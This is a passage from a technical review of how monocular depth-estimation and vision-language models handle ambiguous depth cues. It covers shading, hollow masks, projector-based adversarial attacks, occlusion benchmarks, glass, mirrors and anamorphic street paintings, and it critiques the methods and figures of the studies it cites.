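The evidence about the larger models is thin, because Han and colleagues describe a tendency over a handful of pictures and give no counts. Depth Anything output bumps in every example they describe in words, which could mean that it assumes light from below or only that it favours bumps. Favouring bumps would make sense if most objects in its training pictures bulge outwards. Turning each picture upside down would separate the two explanations, because a model that assumes a particular light direction should switch between bump and dent,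 while a model that favours bumps should output a bump both times.

### Newer models

The study tested the first version of Depth Anything. There appears to be no published bump-and-dent test of the second version or of later depth foundation models, so it is risky to assume that they behave like the first. *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026) examined a different ambiguity, in which something is visible behind a transparent surface. The first version of Depth Anything tended to give the depth of the background, while the general-purpose second version tended to give the depth of the transparent surface. The variants of the second version tuned for outdoor scenes again tended to give the depth of the background. Training data can evidently reverse this tendency within one family of models.

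*Geometric Foundation Model Distillation for Efficient Lunar 3D Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a small model correctly recovered a lunar crater as hollow under three different lights, and concludes that the model has learned from geometry and does not rely on illumination. But the model received a stereo pair, and the shift between the two photographs shows directly whether the middle of a crater is nearer or further than its rim. The result is therefore little evidence of how a model would interpret a single photograph.

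RoSE, the method in *Monocular Normal Estimation via Shading Sequence Estimation* (2026), starts from one picture. It generates a series of grey images showing how the object would look under several known lights, then calculates the normals from them by least squares. This calculation has a definite answer because each known light adds an equation for the same normal. But a bump and a dent would look different under those other lights, so generating the images already involves choosing between them.

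A follow-up to the patch model also allows for paint on the surface. In *Generative Perception of Shape and Material from Differential Motion*, Han, Nishino and Zickler (2025) trained a diffusion model to estimate shape and surface material together, using about 100,000 short clips of rendered objects, most of them turning slightly. On the earlier ambiguous images, it produced bumps, dents and occasionally a flat "postcard" with painted shading. Given a photograph of a carpet printed to look like a hole, it sometimes returned a hole and sometimes a flat carpet. When it returned a hole, it estimated paler paint in the middle than when it returned a flat carpet, because shading accounted for some of the darkness.

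Movement made the answers more accurate. On rendered objects, the mean error of the normals fell from 16.9 degrees when the object stood still to 11.3 degrees when it turned by a few degrees over three frames. Both figures are again averages of the best three answers out of ten. According to the argument of Belhumeur and colleagues, a small unknown turn can distinguish a relief from a flat sheet, but without perspective it can't determine how deep the relief is. The model has to infer the depth from what it has learned about ordinary objects.

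### Hollow masks

People's knowledge of objects can override shading. Most adults who look into the hollow side of a face mask see an ordinary face bulging towards them. Kadem (2026), in *Perception Is All You Need*, reviews research on this hollow-face illusion while proposing a cardboard robot whose hollow eyes would seem to follow the viewer. The illusion persists even with both eyes open, although the difference between the two eyes' views indicates a hollow. In one study that Kadem cites, healthy people mistook hollow faces for bulging ones 99 per cent of the time, but people with schizophrenia did so only about 6 per cent.

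A general preference for bumps would not fully explain this. Turning the mask upside down weakens the illusion considerably, but doing the same to other scenes with reversed depth does not. Babies under eight months don't experience the illusion, which fits the idea that people acquire it by looking at faces.

Under the matte shading model, a hollow mask lit from above has the same shading as a bulging face lit from below, apart from cast shadows and perspective. A viewer who assumed light from above would correctly see a hollow. Most people override that assumption and see a bulging face, accepting unusual lighting rather than an unusual shape. Lighting still has some influence, because familiar shading strengthens the illusion.

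No published study appears to have tested a depth network on a hollow mask. The most useful test image would show the mask lit from above, because a model biased toward overhead light should then output a hollow, while one that relied on the usual shape of faces should output a bulging face. Lighting the mask from below would be less informative, since both models should then output a bulging face. My guess is that depth foundation models would output a face in either case, because their training data probably contains far more faces than hollow masks. People make the same mistake, even when looking with both eyes.

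### Light from a projector

In the cases so far, the misleading light was a lamp or the sun in an unexpected place. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) made parts of objects vanish from the depth map by projecting optimised patterns of coloured light onto them. They used a one-twelfth-scale model of a room containing objects such as a locker, a gas stove and a sofa.

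In this black-box attack, a program projects a pattern, photographs the scene and runs the depth model on the photograph. It then measures how much the object's estimated depth differs from the depth map of the same room without the object. In each round it tries about 30 patterns and uses the better ones to choose the next round's patterns. Optimising on the real equipment made a clear difference. A pattern optimised in simulation made half of the locker vanish in the simulation but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the physical model.

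Kusakabe and colleagues score the result with a presence rate, the average over the object's pixels of

|estimated depth − background depth| / |original depth − background depth|

The score is 1 if the object is fully present and 0 if the background has replaced it. An attack on the small version of Depth Anything V2, using light projected on the locker, reached 0.312. If the locker stood a metre in front of the wall, its estimated surface would be on average 31 centimetres from the wall's depth. In the depth map, only the locker's edges still stood out from the wall. With an older network trained on indoor photographs, the left half of the stove vanished, as did nearly all of the sofa except an armrest the projector had not lit.

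The test on Depth Anything V2 ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 photographs of a scene that must otherwise stay unchanged. That is feasible with a model room but hardly with a parked car outdoors. The patterns are also easy to see, as Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge. The presence rate combines three separate depth maps, so if they used the relative version of Depth Anything V2, some of the drop in that rate could come from a change of scale between images.

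Kusakabe and colleagues don't mention shading as a cue or test why their patterns succeed, so the paper doesn't show that the attack works through shading. A projector makes the light uneven and unfamiliar, but in a single photograph extra light looks the same as paler paint. A surface with an albedo of 0.4 under doubled light is as bright as one with an albedo of 0.8 under the original light. The projected pattern may therefore work much like the printed ones covered in the section on optimised patterns, except that a projector can only brighten a surface.

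The kind of error also gives some reason to doubt that shading is the explanation. False shading should make a flat locker door look curved or tilted, but in the depth maps most of the door moved back to the depth of the wall. Kusakabe and colleagues note that the boundaries between object and background blurred in these maps, which seems more like camouflage. The pattern could equally exploit a peculiarity of each network.

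Three more projections would help to show whether shading explains the effect. Plain white light of the same total brightness would show how much of the effect comes from brightening alone. A smooth gradient that imitates a curved surface would show whether false shading distorts the estimated depth. Cutting the optimised pattern into small pieces and shuffling them would destroy any smooth shading, so if the locker still vanished, shading would be a very unlikely explanation.

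## Occlusion: which surface is in front

An object's boundary, which blurred in the depth maps of the projector attack, is itself a depth cue. Occlusion shows which surface is in front even when the paint, the light and the camera's height are unknown. As with the house behind the lamp post, it is reliable only if the surfaces are opaque and their alignment is not a coincidence.

### T-junctions and how to reverse them

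Where the edge of a table disappears behind a vase, the two outlines form a T. The vase's outline continues past the meeting point and forms the bar, while the table's edge stops there and forms the stem. The bar normally belongs to the nearer surface. People assume that the interrupted shape continues behind that surface, an inference psychologists call amodal completion.

A T-junction alone doesn't prove that anything is hidden. In a brick wall, every vertical joint stops at a horizontal one, so the wall is full of T-junctions although it is flat. *A Computational Model for Amodal Completion* (2015) therefore compares three explanations for two touching shapes: the first is in front, the second is in front, or both are fully visible at the same depth and fit together like jigsaw pieces. In the third case, the picture leaves their depth order ambiguous. The model fails on some drawings in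 which the T-junctions indicate that a square continues behind an incomplete disc. A viewer who expects discs to be complete might prefer to see the disc continuing behind the square.

Cutting a notch in the nearer of two objects can reverse their apparent order. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a square card 20 centimetres wide at 1 metre and another 40 centimetres wide at 2 metres both appear 200 pixels wide. Suppose the near card's upper right corner hides the far card's lower left corner, and the overlap is 100 pixels wide and high. Cutting that overlap, a 10-centimetre square, out of the near card reveals the far card's corner, which exactly fills the gap. The far card now has a complete outline, and the near card's edges stop against it. The two T-junctions are in the same places as before, but bar and stem have swapped, so the far card seems to be in front. Notching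 the far card instead would not change the image, because the near card hides that corner.

The illusion depends on an accidental viewpoint. Moving the camera one centimetre sideways shifts the near card by 10 pixels and the far one by 5. Moving it right opens a five-pixel gap beside the far card, while moving it left makes the near card cover a five-pixel strip of the far one, which reveals the true order.

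*Geometric Collapse* (2026) turns the T-junction rule into a score. A program searches a picture's edges for T-junctions, estimates each one's orientation, and uses the scene's true depth to check whether the stem belongs to the farther surface. The score is the share of junctions that pass. Both junctions in the picture of the notched cards would fail.

### DepthCues: what the features contain

Danier and colleagues built DepthCues, a benchmark of six tasks, to test whether vision models contain information about occlusion and five other depth cues. The occlusion task is to tell whether an object is partly hidden. The other tasks are to locate the horizon, match a shadow to its object, locate the main vanishing point, tell which of two objects is larger in reality, and tell which of two patches on a textured plane is nearer.

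Danier and colleagues left 20 models unchanged and trained probes on their internal features, much as Zhang and colleagues did with polka dots. For occlusion, they averaged a model's features over the visible part of an object, then trained a small network to decide from that average whether something else hid part of the object. The network learned from 24,402 examples from photographs in which people had outlined both the visible and hidden parts of objects. For each model, they tried four layers, kept the best and repeated the probing five times.

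The table below gives the results for six of the models as percentages. ResNet-50 classifies images, SAM cuts objects out of them, and CLIP matches them with captions.

| Model | Occlusion | Horizon | Shadow | Vanishing point | Size | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 81.0 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 96.9 | 83.5 | 90.0 |
| DINOv2 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 94.5 | 83.6 | 80.3 |
| SAM | 78.3 | 62.3 | 74.9 | 89.1 | 76.7 | 77.2 |
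| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 58.4 | 61.3 | 52.5 | 76.0 | 68.3 |
| MiDaS | 74.0 | 71.0 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 83.8 |
| CLIP | 58.4 | 27.6 | 62.5 | 58.4 | 68.4 | 66.7 |

The figures for the horizon and the vanishing point are the percentages of estimates that fell within a set tolerance. The other four tasks each have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Danier and colleagues tried a sample of the tasks themselves and got about 95 per cent right.

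Depth Anything V2 has the best result for occlusion, but ResNet-50 is only 5 points behind, compared with 44 for vanishing points. ResNet-50 even beats MiDaS on occlusion, although MiDaS was built to estimate depth. Danier and colleagues found that occlusion results were more closely related to image classification performance than results for most other cues were. They think this is because detecting that an object is partly hidden requires information about what the whole object looks like.

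That explanation also limits what the occlusion result shows. A probe can learn that people whose feet aren't visible in a photograph are usually behind something, without any information about what is in front of them. Because the task only tests whether an object is incomplete, a model could score well on it without being able to tell which of two surfaces is nearer.

A successful probe also does not show that a model uses the information to estimate depth. Danier and colleagues came closer to testing this by training DINOv2 further on the six tasks, then fitting a linear formula to predict depth from its features. With the new features alone, the share of pixels in indoor photographs whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth fell from 87.8 to 87.1 per cent. It rose to 88.5 per cent when they combined the new features with the original ones. Occlusion probably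 contributed little to this gain, because the extra training improved DINOv2's result on the occlusion task by only 0.8 points, compared with 9.4 for texture.

### O3-D: one cue at a time

*Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* criticises DepthCues for consisting mostly of ordinary photographs, which contain several cues at once. In the paper's hand-labelled sample of 100 DepthCues images, occlusion, height in the picture, relative size and linear perspective each appeared in 60 to 80 per cent.

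Their own dataset, O3-D, starts from scenes designed to give no indication of depth order. Five objects of the same kind stand on a level surface. One, the target, is either larger and farther away than the others or smaller and nearer. From the right camera position, all five look equally big and far away. The experimenters then add a cue. Moving the camera sideways makes the objects overlap, raising it makes nearer objects appear lower in the picture, and moving the target towards or away from the camera changes its apparent size.

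The experimenters rendered 36,745 images in this way, some with two cues, and took 194 similar photographs of cubes, clips and cups on a desk. They also included 171 photographs with uncontrolled cues. They could not test linear perspective, one of the nine cues, by itself, because raising the camera enough to show lines on the ground adds height as a cue. They acknowledge that blur alone doesn't normally show which object is nearer.

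The experimenters asked twelve vision-language models whether the target was nearer or farther than the other objects. For comparison, they also ran the small version of Depth Anything V2 and checked its median depth for the target against that for the other objects. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on rendered images with one cue or none.

| Cue added | Mean of the vision-language models | Depth Anything V2 Small |
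|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 51.8 |
| Height in the picture | 53.7 | 99.4 |
| Relative size | 53.6 | 90.8 |
| Familiar size | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| Focus | 49.4 | 55.7 |
| Occlusion | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| Light and shadow | 48.9 | 51.2 |
| Texture gradient | 48.8 | 54.3 |
| Haze | 48.6 | 58.5 |

Both kinds of model performed at chance when occlusion was the only cue. This is surprising for Depth Anything V2, since overlap seems to be the plainest indication of order. When height was the only cue, Depth Anything V2 was almost always right, even though the five objects looked the same size. It relied on position despite the misleading size, as the driving networks did in van Dijk and de Croon's tests.

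Equal size is also a depth cue, however. Five similar objects that look equally big would normally be equally far away, so the cues conflict in the pictures with occlusion. Depth Anything V2 may detect the overlap but give more weight to the matching sizes. The scoring could also hide a correct response. If the target overlaps only one of the other four objects, and the model changes the depth of only that one, the median for all four may hardly change.

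On 99 photographs with a single cue, however, Depth Anything V2 was right 96 per cent of the time, making only about four errors across all the cues. Unless the set contained very few photographs with occlusion, the model is unlikely to have been guessing on those. Real photographs may contain faint shadows or blur that the experimenters did not intend, which could have helped the model. Even so, its chance-level result on rendered images shouldn't be taken as a general finding about the model.

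Two pictures made with intact and notched cards would provide a more direct test. The cards would have the same sizes and positions in both pictures, and only which card's outline is complete would differ. A model that relies on T-junctions should reverse the cards' depth order from one picture to the other.

### Answers that depend on the question

Vision-language models can give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the picture, so O3-D varied the questions too. It used 1,026 different prompts, swapped the order of the possible answers, and marked the objects with coloured shapes to show which one a question referred to.

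The wording of the question often had a large effect on accuracy. When the target was farther away, Phi-3.5 was right 35 per cent of the time if asked whether the target was closer or farther, and 90 per cent of the time if asked whether it was behind the others. A model that habitually answers yes would get the second question right. BLIP2 nearly always answered that the target was near, and VILA1.5 mostly chose whichever answer came first. For all twelve models, accuracy on near targets varied more between types of question than between types of cue. The experimenters had to leave out "not sure" as an answer because the models almost always chose it.

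They conclude that no model performed above chance. This fits the overall scores, which ranged from 47 to 56 per cent, but GPT-4.1 mini got 72 per cent right with height as the only cue and 63 per cent with relative size. It got 49 per cent with occlusion, so it probably understood the question but didn't use the overlap. The twelve models are mostly small and none is recent, so larger models may do better.

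### How much of DepthCues survives the objection

The objection about mixed cues barely weakens the claim that vision models contain information useful for the six tasks. A vanishing point is in the same place whatever other cues a photograph contains, and a probe must have relevant information to locate it. For texture, Danier and colleagues had already rendered plain textured planes and flipped them at random so that height in the picture would not reveal the answer.

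A probe might predict occlusion better than chance even if the model detects no boundaries. Small, distant objects in a crowd are more likely to be partly hidden, so recognising a crowd could be enough. Danier and colleagues ran a control in which the probe received only the object's position in the image, but this does not rule out clues from neighbouring objects.

The claim that models use these cues to estimate depth is easier to challenge. Danier and colleagues support it by showing that models that do well on DepthCues also tend to estimate depth well. But a model may do well at both because it is better at interpreting photographs in general, not because it uses the cues to estimate depth.

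The O3-D paper also reports that the correlation between models' rankings on occlusion and relative size was 0.75 in DepthCues but only 0.07 in O3-D. It takes this as a sign that O3-D separates the cues better. However, chance would produce the same result, because the rankings of twelve models that are mostly guessing would be largely random.

### Two surfaces at one pixel

Glass breaks the assumption that each pixel shows one opaque surface. A camera pointed at a shop window records light from the glass and from the goods behind it in the same pixel, but a depth map stores only one distance per pixel. The outline of a mannequin partly behind the window can cross the edge of the glass, forming an X, whereas it would stop at the edge of an opaque surface and form a T.

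*One Scene, Two Depths*, which found opposite tendencies in the two versions of Depth Anything, uses 3,161 photographs from a glass-detection dataset. For each photograph, annotators labelled which of two points is nearer, once for the glass and once for the scene behind it. The two labels conflict in 1,378 photographs. For example, a glass wall may recede towards the right while the room behind it has a sofa on the right and a long corridor on the left. The left point is nearer on the glass but farther away in the room.

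A model's preference on these photographs is

α = accuracy for the background − accuracy for the glass

When the glass and the background put the two points in opposite orders, a depth map that agrees with one contradicts the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100 per cent. The large version of Depth Anything V2 matched the glass in 65.3 per cent of these photographs and the background in 34.7 per cent, so α, the background accuracy minus the glass accuracy, was −30.6 points. For the first version of Depth Anything, α was +90.4 points. When the two layers had the same order, Depth Anything V2 was right 98.5 per cent of the time, so difficulty in comparing the points doesn't explain its split results.

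The experimenters suspect that the preferences come from the training data. Laser sensors may measure through glass to the wall behind it, whereas ultrasound can measure the distance to the glass. For rendered images, someone has to specify where a ray of light should stop. Both the glass and the wall are visible surfaces, but a robot about to drive into a glass door needs the distance to the door.

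They then tried to recover the other surface without retraining the model. A Laplacian filter replaces each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value, which turns uniform areas grey and leaves mainly edges. They ran the same model on this filtered image and combined its output with the output for the original photograph. The following table shows the results, in per cent, for the photographs with conflicting labels.

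| Model | Follows the glass, photograph | Follows the glass, filtered image | Both orders correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 4.8 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 65.3 | 15.9 | 52.2 |
| The same, tuned for indoor scenes | 69.6 | 33.5 | 42.5 |
| The same, tuned for outdoor scenes | 36.2 | 40.8 | 17.6 |
| DepthPro | 67.6 | 46.2 | 31.1 |
| DPT | 10.2 | 55.2 | 46.4 |

The pair of depth maps from Depth Anything V2 showed both orders correctly in about half of these photographs, whereas a single map can show only one order. When the image was blurred instead of filtered, the pair showed both correctly in only 4.5 per cent. The filter had a much weaker effect on several other models.

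The filter seems to change which surface Depth Anything V2 generally favours, and the result does not require the model to store a second depth map that the filter reveals. The model's output matched the glass in 65.3 per cent of the photographs and the background in 84.1 per cent of the filtered images. If these answers were independent, both would be correct in 0.653 × 0.841, or 55 per cent, of cases, slightly more than the observed 52.2 per cent. The experimenters also say that their examples do not establish that the model stores two maps.

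The method recovers only the order of two points, not their distances, and it needs labelled examples to identify which map describes the glass. Filtering the images also lowered Depth Anything V2's share of accurate pixels on ETH3D, a set of ordinary scenes, from 83.9 to 76.2 per cent. A more conventional approach did slightly better on the conflicting photographs. It took the background depth from the first version of Depth Anything, used another program to locate the glass, and filled in the glass's depth from the surrounding frame. This approach got both orders right in 55.2 per cent of cases, or 69.2 per cent when given the true outline of the glass.

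All this evidence concerns glass, although the subtitle refers to geometric ambiguity in general. The experimenters excluded ordinary occlusion because an opaque object blocks the light from behind it, and they left other transparent materials to future work. In their examples, the filter failed on textured, semi-transparent surfaces, where edges from the two layers mix. The next section covers the separate problem of mirrors and screens, which show scenes that are not behind them.

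### False edges as an attack

It is unclear whether anyone has published an attack that works by faking an occlusion boundary. In one scene from the roadside object attack, a sign hid the base of a tree and the tree's estimated distance increased, but the sign really was in front of the tree. Some tests of vision-language models, covered in a later section, also hide the place where an object touches the ground.

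*Geometric Collapse* evaluates defences against depth cues that the rest of the picture doesn't support. An edge-consistency check reduced the error, measured against the clean picture, from 0.225 to 0.156. The paper concludes that such filtering cannot fully undo the damage once a model has built a false cue into the whole depth map. A vehicle couldn't use the paper's T-junction score to detect a fake boundary, because calculating the score requires the true depth.

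Notched objects would be a poor way to mislead a moving car. Suppose two boards stand 20 and 40 metres ahead, and the corner of the notch appears 100 pixels to the side of the direction of travel. With the same 1,000-pixel camera, the corners are about 3 pixels out of line after the car has driven one metre and 19 pixels after five. The shapes in a painted T-junction stay aligned as the car approaches because they are on the same surface.

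## Flat pictures of deep scenes: street paintings, screens and a painted wall

A painter who controls a whole surface can fake perspective, shading, foreshortening and occlusion together, so that the depth cues in the picture all agree. A viewer usually has to look at the picture's surroundings or see it from a second position to tell that it is flat. Street artists paint pictures like this, and in 2025 a YouTuber drove a car into a wall printed with a picture of the road ahead.

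### Painting along lines of sight

An anamorphic street painting looks solid from one marked spot. To design one, the artist imagines an object standing on the pavement and draws a line from the viewer's eye through each point of it. Each line continues until it reaches the ground, and the artist paints the point there. For an eye E metres above the ground and a point h metres up and d metres away, the line meets the ground at a distance of

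D = d × E / (E − h)

Suppose an artist wants a box 1 metre tall to appear 4 metres away from a viewer whose eye is 1.6 metres above the pavement. The bottom edge of the box's front is painted 4 metres from the viewer, and the top edge is painted at 4 × 1.6 / 0.6, or about 10.7 metres. The painted front is therefore 6.7 metres long. It also widens towards the far end, so if the box is 1 metre wide, its painted top edge is 2.7 metres wide. The stretching is uneven, because the lower half of the front takes up 1.8 metres of pavement and the upper half 4.9 metres.

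Points at or above eye level cannot be painted on the ground, because a line from the viewer's eye through such a point never reaches the ground. An artist who wants to show something taller than the viewer needs a wall. Pits are easier because the imagined points are below the pavement (h is negative), so the lines reach the pavement first. A pit whose opening runs from 4 to 6 metres away from the viewer takes up only those two metres of pavement, however deep it seems.

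From the marked spot, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records the top edge of the painted box 150 pixels below the horizon, exactly where a real box's top edge would appear. If the camera moves one metre forward, the real edge would shift to 200 pixels below the horizon, but the painted one shifts only to 165. Moving one metre to the side instead spoils the illusion more, because a real box's upright edges would stay upright in the image, while a painted upright edge straight ahead of the marked spot leans by 32 degrees.

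Crouching distorts the box less. When the viewer's eye is at 1.2 metres, every height the painting depicts shrinks by a quarter, and the picture fits an upright box 75 centimetres tall. So the painting shows the intended box from only one point, but from points directly above or below that one, it shows a believable box of a different height.

### Two cameras and a flat picture

A stereo camera takes two photographs at once from different positions. If its lenses are 12 centimetres apart and both have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point Z metres away shifts by 120/Z pixels between the photographs. If a picture of a corridor hangs on a wall 3 metres away, every point in it shifts by 40 pixels, including the painted far end. The far end of a real corridor, 10 metres away, would shift by 12 pixels. A program that matches points between the photographs should therefore detect that the picture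 is flat, however good the painting is.

To test this, Yao and colleagues assembled a dataset of almost 3,000 scenes with five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures on paper, videos replayed on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other reflective surfaces. They claim 200,000 images, but their own counts add up to about 180,000, nearly all of them for training.

Most of the training images are frames from web videos. A vision-language model and then human annotators narrowed 52 million frames to 176,530. To give each frame a correct depth map, annotators marked the illusion and a piece of the flat surface around it. A program fitted a plane to Depth Anything V2's estimates for that piece and extended the plane across the illusion. Web searches turned up few mirrors, so Yao and colleagues used video generators such as Sora to produce 2,382 frames of mirrors.

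The test images are 617 frames of 72 real scenes, photographed with a stereo camera next to a laser-based depth camera. They show only paintings, pictures and replayed videos. For reflective and transparent objects, Yao and colleagues used Booster, an existing set of indoor stereo photographs. They did no real-world test on holograms. The table below gives the percentage of pixels whose estimated stereo shift was wrong by more than two pixels.

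| Program | Input | Flat pictures | Booster, transparent areas | Booster, other areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 61.5 | 78.0 | 47.3 |
| DepthPro, fitted to the true scale | One image | 45.0 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| VGGT | Several views | 53.3 | 72.2 | 32.3 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 24.3 | 67.8 | 13.1 |
| Yao and colleagues' own method | Stereo pair | 26.7 | 56.8 | 10.1 |

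Yao and colleagues claim that flat illusions seriously fool both monocular and stereo depth estimation. For stereo programs, the results support this on glass but hardly on flat pictures. On the flat pictures, RAFT-Stereo, a standard stereo program, had an average depth error of 4 per cent, and only 3 per cent of its pixels were off by more than five pixels. The corresponding figures for Depth Anything V2 were 14 and 31 per cent.

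Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) interpret these figures the same way in *The 3D Mirage*. They note that ordinary stereo programs already do very well on highly textured illusions, because the texture looks the same in both views, and that the new method's main advantage is on mirrors. Yao and colleagues partly concede this in their introduction, where they write that matching fails at special materials such as glass and mirrors.

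VGGT, a large network that reconstructs scenes from several views, better supports their broader claim. It had more than one view of each picture but did little better than Depth Anything V2. Yao and colleagues think such networks rely heavily on what single images usually look like. A second view evidently helps only if the program gives it enough weight.

Stereo also did better on MonoTrap, a smaller benchmark introduced in *Stereo Anywhere* (Bartolomei, Tosi and colleagues, 2024). Its 26 scenes contain flat patterns that imitate holes in walls and floors or see-through surfaces. The average depth error was 53 per cent for Depth Anything V2 and 48 per cent for DepthPro, both monocular models, but 5 per cent for RAFT-Stereo, which was trained only on computer-generated scenes. A more robust way of fitting the scale, which gives less weight to badly fitting pixels, lowered the two monocular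 errors to 28 and 21 per cent. Much of the original monocular error therefore came from the fitting, but the gap to stereo remained large.

Mirrors are different because a reflection behaves like a scene behind the glass. Suppose a mirror hangs 3 metres from the camera, and a lamp stands 2 metres in front of the mirror. The lamp's light travels 5 metres to the camera by way of the mirror, so the reflection shifts by 24 pixels between the two photographs, whereas the mirror's surface would shift by 40. The stereo program matches the points correctly, but it computes a distance of 5 metres, which is wrong if the goal is to locate the mirror. Bartolomei and colleagues say that stereo treats a mirror as a window. Moving the camera doesn't help, because the reflection also moves like something 5 metres away.

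### Combining the two estimates

Stereo programs are reliable on paintings but not on mirrors, while a monocular model may well recognize a mirror from its frame and place it on the wall. Yao and colleagues therefore compute both estimates and try to decide, area by area, whether to trust stereo.

They give the photograph and the two estimates to a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL, and ask it whether the image contains transparent or reflective objects. A further network turns the model's internal features, rather than its written answer, into a confidence map that shows where the stereo estimate is likely to be right. The method then finds the scale and offset that align the monocular estimate with the stereo estimate where confidence is high, and merges the two.

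Adding the vision-language model lowered the share of wrong pixels in Booster's transparent areas from 68.5 to 56.8 per cent. Depth Anything V2 alone had a marginally lower average error there, at 7.2 pixels compared with 7.3. On flat pictures, the combined method did slightly worse than RAFT-Stereo. This is unsurprising, since the vision-language model is asked about materials. Yao and colleagues say that misleading textures are too varied to describe in words.

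The task may not need a vision-language model, either. Bartolomei and colleagues combine stereo with Depth Anything V2 and use a simpler rule for mirrors. Where the monocular estimate is confident and clearly nearer than the stereo one, their program discards the more distant matches. Its error exceeded two pixels at 9.0 per cent of all Booster pixels, compared with 13.8 per cent for Yao and colleagues' method. The two tests may differ in detail, but RAFT-Stereo scored almost the same in both, 17.8 and 17.6 per cent. Bartolomei and colleagues trained their method on a single processor, while Yao and colleagues' took nearly 20 days on four.

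The mirror rule could backfire on some street paintings. A painted pit seems further away than the pavement, so the rule would not apply, and the program would keep the correct stereo estimate. But a painted box seems to stand up from the pavement. A confident monocular estimate would then be nearer than the stereo one, as with a mirror, and the program might discard the correct stereo estimate. The illusions that Bartolomei and colleagues describe in MonoTrap all suggest extra depth, so their good result there, an error of 3.5 per cent, doesn't show how the rule would handle a painted box.

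### Removing the surroundings

A program with only a single photograph can still use the surroundings of a painting as evidence. If the kerbs and paving on either side run straight past an apparent pit, the pit may be painted. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much depth models depend on such context by running them on the same paintings with and without it.

The dataset contains 468 photographs of chalk anamorphoses, murals and large advertisements. About 80 per cent show outdoor scenes, and about 40 per cent have real people or objects on or near the illusion. Annotators outlined every painted area and excluded the real objects. A program then cut four random crops from each photograph, each centred on the painting, which fills at least 40 per cent of the crop. This gives 1,872 pairs, each with a full view and a crop.

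There is no measured depth for these photographs, so Nguyen and colleagues measure the curvature of the estimated depth instead. A pavement or wall is nearly flat, so its depth should change at an even rate from pixel to pixel. If a, b and c are the estimated depths at three neighbouring pixels, a − 2b + c is zero when the depths change evenly, as in 4, 5, 6, and nonzero when there is a bump, as in 4, 7, 6. The first measure, the deviation score, adds up the largest tenth of these values within each painting and combines the results for the full views and the crops. The second, the confusion score, compares a painting's average curvature in the full view with that in the crop. A model that estimates the same depths with and without the surroundings gets a low confusion score, even if those depths are wrong.

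Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the scores respond to the illusions by using an image editor to replace the paintings in four scenes with plain surfaces. The deviation score was 861 with the paintings and 54 without them. Adding noise to the plain versions raised the score to 65 at most. The test covered only four scenes, but the difference is large.

They then tested 17 models or model versions. The table below shows some of the results, including those for their own retrained model, with the confusion scores multiplied by 1,000.

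| Model | Deviation | Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything, large | 495 | 0.60 |
| ZoeDepth | 589 | 1.51 |
| DepthPro | 649 | 1.60 |
| MiDaS | 670 | 0.92 |
| Depth Anything V2, large | 995 | 1.47 |
| The same, tuned for outdoor scenes | 1,085 | 3.92 |
| Marigold | 1,427 | 4.70 |
| DepthFM | 2,083 | 10.13 |
| Depth Anything V2, large, retrained on illusions | 59 | 0.19 |

Every unmodified model scored far above the plain surfaces, which suggests that paintings mislead all of them. The ranking of the models is less meaningful, partly because sharp edges raise the score. Depth Anything V2 scored twice as high as its predecessor, but Nguyen and colleagues found that it often draws the same false shape with sharper edges. The program also rescales the depths within each painting to a common range before measuring curvature, so a false ripple of two centimetres can count as much as a false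 pit of two metres.

A low score does not guarantee a correct answer either. The basic-sized version tuned for outdoor scenes sometimes predicted a smooth patch at constant depth where there was a pavement painting, as if an upright obstacle stood in the road. Such a patch scores low because it has almost no curvature inside it.

Curvature was consistently higher in the crops than in the full views for the versions of Depth Anything that Nguyen and colleagues plotted. In one example, Depth Anything V2 estimated a painted stretch of road as flat from an image of the whole street, but as a large obstacle from an image of only the painting. The versions tuned for outdoor scenes depended most on context, apparently because they rely on horizons and kerbs. Van Dijk and de Croon found that older driving networks also used an expected layout of road and horizon.

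Some of the increase may come from higher resolution rather than missing context. Depth models usually resize their input to a standard size, so the model receives a cropped painting at higher resolution than the same painting in a full view. It could then estimate the same false shape in finer detail, which would raise the curvature. Covering the surroundings with plain grey, without enlarging the painting, would separate the two effects.

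### Teaching a model that paintings are flat

Nguyen and colleagues retrained the large version of Depth Anything V2 on 421 of their scenes and kept 47 for testing. They froze the original model and added about four million trainable parameters to a copy. Inside a painting, the training loss penalized curvature and any difference between the copy's predicted depth and planes fitted to a narrow ring of surface around the painting. Outside the painting, it penalized any difference from the original model's predictions. One in five training examples was an ordinary street photograph, so that the copy would not learn to flatten everything.

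After one pass through the data, the deviation score had fallen by 94 per cent and the confusion score by 87 per cent. On the flat pictures of Yao and colleagues, which the model had not trained on, the share of pixels with an error of more than two pixels also fell, from 61.5 to 26.7 per cent, close to RAFT-Stereo's 24.3 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the retrained model, because its estimates are fitted to the true scale before scoring, while those of a stereo program do not need this adjustment.

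Performance on ordinary pictures changed little. In a test of judging which of two points is nearer, accuracy was 96.1 per cent, compared with 97.1 per cent for a version trained without the penalty on illusions. Errors rose very slightly on KITTI and fell slightly on indoor photographs. The remedy transferred less well to Marigold, where it lowered the deviation score by 44 per cent but increased the error on indoor photographs by about a tenth.

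A low deviation score can be misleading. When Nguyen and colleagues tried a cruder version of the remedy, retraining the model's whole encoder, the score dropped to 28, less than half that of their preferred method. The model had become good at predicting smooth surfaces, but its depth estimates were now so poor that it got only 58.5 per cent of the nearer-point questions right, when guessing would get about 50.

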